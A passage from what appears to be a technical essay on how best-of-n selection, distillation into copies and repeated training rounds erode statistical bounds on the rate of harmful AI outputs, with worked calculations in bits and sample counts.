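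Their practical algorithm uses a cruder penalty of ln 16, or 2.77, which applies only when an output scores below both anchor samples. On average, this matches the ideal penalty for a median output. For an output that beats only 1% of the anchor's outputs, the average penalty is 2.7 instead of the ideal 4.6, so this part of the training pushes less strongly against the very worst outputs.

The most important difference for safety is that the cap on likelihood ratios doesn't apply to a copy, because the copy is a new model that can generalise in unexpected ways. If a best-of-16 policy does harm 16 times in a million, and the KL divergence from the copy to that policy is only 0.01 nats, the copy could still do harm about 0.25% of the time, more than 150 times as often. Training also changes shared parameters, so it can affect answers to prompts that the developers never used.

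### What a usable limit would have to count

A limit on harm would have to cover every step and every round of selection since the original imitation policy. It is natural to add up the logarithm of n rather than the KL divergence, because the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the cap on the total likelihood ratio. One choice among 16 counts as 4 bits, ten such steps count as 40 bits, and five rounds of training on ten-step selection count as 200 bits.

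The ten-step plan has a rarity of about 33 bits. Selecting once among 16 whole plans falls 29 bits short of that, which gives the limit of 1.6 in a billion. Forty bits is more than the plan's rarity, so the cap no longer rules anything out.

The count should include any best-of-n sampling that produced training data. It should also include selection by users, who may regenerate an answer several times and continue from the one they like best. Reinforcement learning and imperfect copying are harder to include, because no value of n limits how much they raise an output's probability.

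A developer can restart the count by measuring the rate of harm in the newly trained model, but stepwise selection makes this impractical. By the earlier calculation, bounding the rate of harm at one in 1,000 uses takes about 48,000 harmless samples for a single best-of-16 selection and about 3 × 10¹⁵ harmless runs for ten such steps. The developer therefore has to test the complete system instead, and repeat the test after any change to the model, the scorer, or the number of candidates or steps.
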